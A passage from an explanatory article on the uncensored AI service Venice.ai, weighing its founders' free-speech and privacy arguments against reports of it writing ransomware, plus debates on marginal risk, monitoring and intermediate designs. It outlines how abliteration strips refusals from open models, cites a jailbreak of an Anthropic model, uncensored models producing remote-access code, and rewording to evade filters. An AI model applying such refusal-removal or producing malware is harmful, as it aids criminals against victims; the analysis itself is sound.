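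Governments outside the United States acted faster against Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation in January 2026 while the government announced plans for further legislation. In February, Biometric Update reported that Britain's data-protection regulator had opened an inquiry and that French prosecutors had raided X's offices in France. These actions concerned a company that publishes the images its chatbot makes, so regulators might treat Venice.ai differently. DiResta and Szóka say that EU and British law can require independent audits to check a model's training data for illegal content. Since other companies trained most of Venice.ai's models, such an audit would probably start with those companies.

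## The company's defence and the dispute over uncensored access

Venice's founders have seldom discussed particular crimes, but they have explained at length why they oppose restrictions on AI. In a blog post introducing the service, which GeekWire quoted in early 2025, Voorhees complained of "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship" in the leading AI apps. He compared a conversation with an AI to private thought, and argued that Venice should not regulate either.

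A few weeks before Certo published its tests, Voorhees described Venice to Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*, as the next step in a history of limiting the state's reach, a "separation of mind and state". He said that people had first separated church from state, that the "cypherpunks" of the 1990s had then used encryption to put language beyond the state's reach, and that Bitcoin's pioneers had tried to do the same for money. The comparison with encryption is only partly apt, because an encryption program scrambles a message that someone has already written, whereas Venice.ai can write the message and so contributes far more to a phishing email.

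Teana Baker-Taylor, then Venice's chief operating officer, made a similar case. The Block (2024) described her as a co-founder, but later coverage gives that title to Proudman. In the summary of her November 2024 conference talk, *The Future of AI*, Baker-Taylor (2024) warned that a few powerful companies could become the arbiters of truth and argued that no entity, public or private, should have that power. She had also called privacy "a human right under threat" when Venice launched, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice*.

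Many of the founders' examples concern opinion and offence. On a 2024 podcast that Unchained summarised, they complained of AI services that refused to draw white people and of companies that might censor their models to please the Chinese government. Proudman told GeekWire that Venice's system prompt instructed models to "speak freely and reduce concerns about offending people". These complaints about censorship are reasonable, but they don't explain why a service should write ransomware. A company that refuses to write a keylogger isn't suppressing anyone's views. Voorhees could reply that a company able to block keyloggers can also block opinions, and that nobody should trust it to stop at keyloggers. That is a fair worry about the company's power, but it supports narrow, public rules at least as well as it supports having almost none.

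Venice also decides which models to offer. Voorhees told Chris that the company "stress-tests" models for censorship and leaves some of them off the platform. Customers can choose among the remaining models and change the system prompt, so they have more control than on most services.

### What Voorhees said when asked about harm

Chris asked Voorhees how he addressed regulators or users who worried about harmful content. Voorhees replied that Venice didn't care to address people who were "concerned" about "safety" at the expense of free speech. He argued that creating content harms nobody, and that the possibility of later misuse no more justifies limiting speech with a machine than limiting speech with a pencil. Earlier in the interview he had gone further, saying that no exchange with a machine could be unethical "because there is no victim".

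The pencil comparison leaves out skill. Venice.ai may be a great help to someone who wants to write spyware but can't program, while a pencil is no help at all. A supplier that knowingly provides the difficult part of a crime can share responsibility for it, even though Voorhees is right that the harm usually comes later and that the person who commits it bears most of the blame.

The claim that there is no victim is false for some images, because a sexual picture made from a real person's photograph wrongs that person even if nobody else sees it. The claim is also doubtful for some text. One person interviewed for NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* worried about isolated users whom a chatbot might encourage "down a darker path". The user could be the victim in such a conversation. Voorhees also expects AI agents to manage people's communications and billing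 disputes, and an agent that sends a fraudulent email affects someone outside the conversation.

Proudman has been less absolute than Voorhees. In July 2026 he told GeekWire that Venice included some safeguards against abuse and illegal activity, which would be hard to reconcile with Voorhees's principle if it allowed no exceptions. Venice's filter against sexual images of children suggests that the company accepts it should refuse some requests, but the founders haven't published a principle that explains which ones.

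### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration gave opponents of central control a strong example in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down access to both late on a Friday, within about a week of releasing them. According to a post by the commentator Mike Masnick, listed among Techdirt's *Claude stories*, the trigger was a jailbreak. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

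Customers who had started to rely on those models lost them because of a decision they had no say in. Voorhees and Baker-Taylor had warned about this kind of dependence. A government can't so easily withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

But most of Venice's customers haven't downloaded the models they use. The models run on machines that Venice or its suppliers control, and some are proprietary. The company is American, so it would have to obey a similar order about a model on its own service. The episode is therefore a better argument for running a model at home than for subscribing to Venice.ai. The government stepped in after someone had defeated a model's safeguards, so critics can also argue that companies selling very capable models with few safeguards may invite more state control.

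### Whether restricting one service would change much

The founders' reliance on open-weight models suggests a more practical defence, which is that restricting Venice.ai would achieve little because people can get the models elsewhere. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a product adds beyond what other available tools already allow. If someone could easily have made the same phishing email with a downloaded model, Venice.ai's marginal risk in that case is close to zero.

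Uncensored models are plentiful. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Abliteration, which grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, removes a model's refusals. A developer compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern most closely tied to refusing, and edits the parameters so that the model can no longer produce it. The model keeps most of its other abilities. A free program called Heretic now automates the process.

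The figure of 6,500 is for models on a site, not users, and many of the models are probably versions of the same few originals. But some are powerful. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but people can now download something considerably more dangerous than the basic ransomware Certo got from Venice.ai.

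Removing one supplier can also lead users to get the same tools elsewhere. The image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Its users then organised to save the models, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The same pressure might have less effect on Venice, which accepts cryptocurrency. But 404 Media counted files rather than people, so its figure doesn't rule out that some of Civitai's users gave up when the models moved.

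That possibility supports the best reply to the marginal-risk argument. Downloading a model is free, but the user still has to choose a version, install the software and find a computer that can run it, whereas a Venice.ai customer only has to open a web page. The strongest models also generally need far more than a home computer. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering everyone models without safeguards. Fortune (2025) made a similar point about Matthew Livelsberger, who asked ChatGPT about explosive targets and ammunition before killing himself in a Cybertruck loaded with explosives in Las Vegas. He could have found the information elsewhere online, but ChatGPT made it easier to get. His case is also awkward for critics of Venice, because he used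 a mainstream service with safeguards.

The underground market offers some evidence that convenience matters. On 24 August 2026 the security company Sophos found an advertisement for Luciferus on the hacking forum Exploit. The advertisement promised an AI service that would answer "without moral or ethical restrictions". Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the advertised plans cost between $35 and $75 a month, although the seller's website listed lower prices. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. The service supplied source code, which Sophos didn't run. The seller claimed to have built the model, but Sophos suspected, with low confidence, that it was a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

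If Sophos is right, the seller is charging for something customers could download for free, which would make little sense if the download were just as easy to use. However, an advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought the service, and criminals may also pay because the seller seems to be on their side.

This reply works less well against Venice in particular because Venice now has legal competitors that are just as convenient. In September 2026, a company called Abliteration began selling $20-a-month access to models with their refusals removed (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* gives developers a single connection to altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several suppliers. If Venice tightened its rules, a customer who wanted malicious code could switch to one of these services within minutes.

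But each of these companies can make the same excuse by pointing to the others. A government that restricted all hosted services would leave people with downloads, forum sellers and services abroad, which are less convenient or less trustworthy. The United States has no such rule. SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report from Taiwan, noted that no federal policy required AI developers to build in particular safeguards, and that a voluntary scheme for checking major developers' new models didn't cover open-source ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised American companies for selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

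Researchers could measure how much Venice.ai's convenience helps beginners by giving some an account and others only a list of downloadable models, setting both groups the same harmless simulated attack, and comparing how many finish it. Until someone does this, the marginal-risk argument is fairly convincing for skilled criminals but much less so for impatient beginners.

### Privacy and the detection of threats

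The founders' other main argument is that stored chats are dangerous in themselves. On Unchained's podcast they called such records "honeypots" for hackers. Proudman told GeekWire that the chats can include health records and legal questions, and that a single breach, disgruntled employee, subpoena or change in government policy is enough to expose them. Voorhees told SiliconANGLE that surveillance of people's thoughts was becoming the industry's defining risk, ahead of what the models can do. Venice calls itself an "AI safety company" on these grounds.

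An arrest in Florida a few months later showed how an AI company that monitors conversations can respond to threats. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and alerted the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies detained her at home without incident and that prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September. She said she used AI like a "diary".

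She faces up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). These are allegations. The account of how the case began comes from investigators, and Anthropic had not confirmed it when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) described the case. Hers was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware article linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

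Anthropic's approach may have prevented a shooting, or it may have led to the arrest of someone who was venting to a machine and would never have hurt anyone. The police had to act before they could know which. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, so much depends on its reviewers' judgement. Outsiders can't judge how much the system reduces users' privacy without knowing how many harmless conversations the reviewers read for each one they refer. People who know about the arrests may also stop confiding in Claude, including some whom a calm answer might have helped.

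If the same messages had been sent on Venice.ai, probably nobody would have reviewed them. Venice says it keeps no chats, and it isn't known to have a review team like Anthropic's. This protects a patient asking about an embarrassing illness or a worker planning to report an employer. But the company would also miss a sincere threat, and police with a warrant might later get an email address and an IP address but no conversation. If someone used Claude through Venice, Anthropic could still flag the messages but might not be able to find the person in time.

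The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Proudman fears the trove of chats that builds up when a service keeps them for months, but a service can check messages for threats as they pass through without keeping them. It could delete ordinary conversations at once and save only those a filter flagged for human review, which would greatly reduce the damage from a breach. But its users would have to accept that it might save their most sensitive messages, which Venice promises not to do.

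### Legitimate users and intermediate designs

Strict filters also turn away people with good reasons for asking. A security tester hired to break into a company's systems may need a convincing phishing email to see which employees fall for it. A crime novelist may want a frightening monologue, and a researcher may need hateful messages to train a filter that catches them. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models without safeguards could help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and another interviewee said that police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. SUN MEDIA reported that Abliteration seemed to target developers who found mainstream models such as Fable 5 too cautious.

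None of this shows how many legitimate requests mainstream services refuse, but the need is real. Even so, not everyone needs a service with hardly any limits. The novelist doesn't need working ransomware, and the security tester, who might, usually has an employer and a contract to show that the work is authorised.

Anthropic uses that difference. According to Masnick, it offered Mythos 5 only to companies it had vetted, while anyone could use Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards. If a Fable 5 user appeared to be planning something harmful, the service would switch them to a less capable model. Vetting favours established companies over freelancers and students, who may have no way to prove their purpose. The June jailbreak also suggests that vetting doesn't remove the need for reliable safeguards.

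Verified access is compatible with Venice's promise not to store chats, because checking who someone is doesn't require reading what they write. It is harder to reconcile with Venice's offer of anonymous use, though Venice could ask for proof only from people who wanted its least restricted models. An outside organisation could check the documents and issue a cryptographic pass that proves the holder is eligible without revealing their name. Tracing a pass-holder who committed a crime would then be difficult, so the system would deter casual misuse more than determined misuse.

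A narrow ban places fewer demands on customers. SUN MEDIA reports that Abliteration's model still refuses to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that it can't make images or video. A company can train such refusals into a model, so they work without a record of the conversation, even in Venice's encrypted modes. Choosing which categories to ban is difficult. A ban on sexual material involving children is fairly clear, but a program that encrypts files may be a backup tool or ransomware, and security testers deliberately write phishing emails identical to those of criminals.

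Hugging Face has run into this problem. Its policy bans models designed to produce malicious code, but not every model whose safeguards someone has removed. Enforcement of a rule about a model's purpose can easily end up depending on the model's name. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber", Stokel-Walker reports. The same developer's other altered GLM-5.3 stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

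Some providers let customers set the rules. On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, Abliteration offers businesses a system for setting their own limits and auditing staff use, and says it retains nothing by default. A bank, for example, could let its security team generate attack code while blocking everyone else. Venice could offer this without weakening its privacy promises, as long as the bank rather than Venice kept the audit records. But it would not stop a criminal who held the account and set the rules himself.

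Venice's most practical option is probably a filter that reads each request, blocks those in a short list of forbidden categories, and keeps no records. Venice could run it on its proxy for ordinary requests and inside the sealed environment for end-to-end encrypted ones, where the hardware's signed certificate could let customers check that the filter sent nothing to Venice. Without records, though, a persistent user would have unlimited attempts to find wording that got past the filter. Venice could slow such users down by counting each account's blocked requests without saving the text, but the count would reveal a little about the customer.

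Such a filter might have stopped several of Certo's bluntly worded requests, but it would not have sent anyone to the Florida woman's home, and it would sometimes hinder security testers. Venice could adopt it and still promise not to keep chats, but it would have to weaken its promise of an uncensored service.
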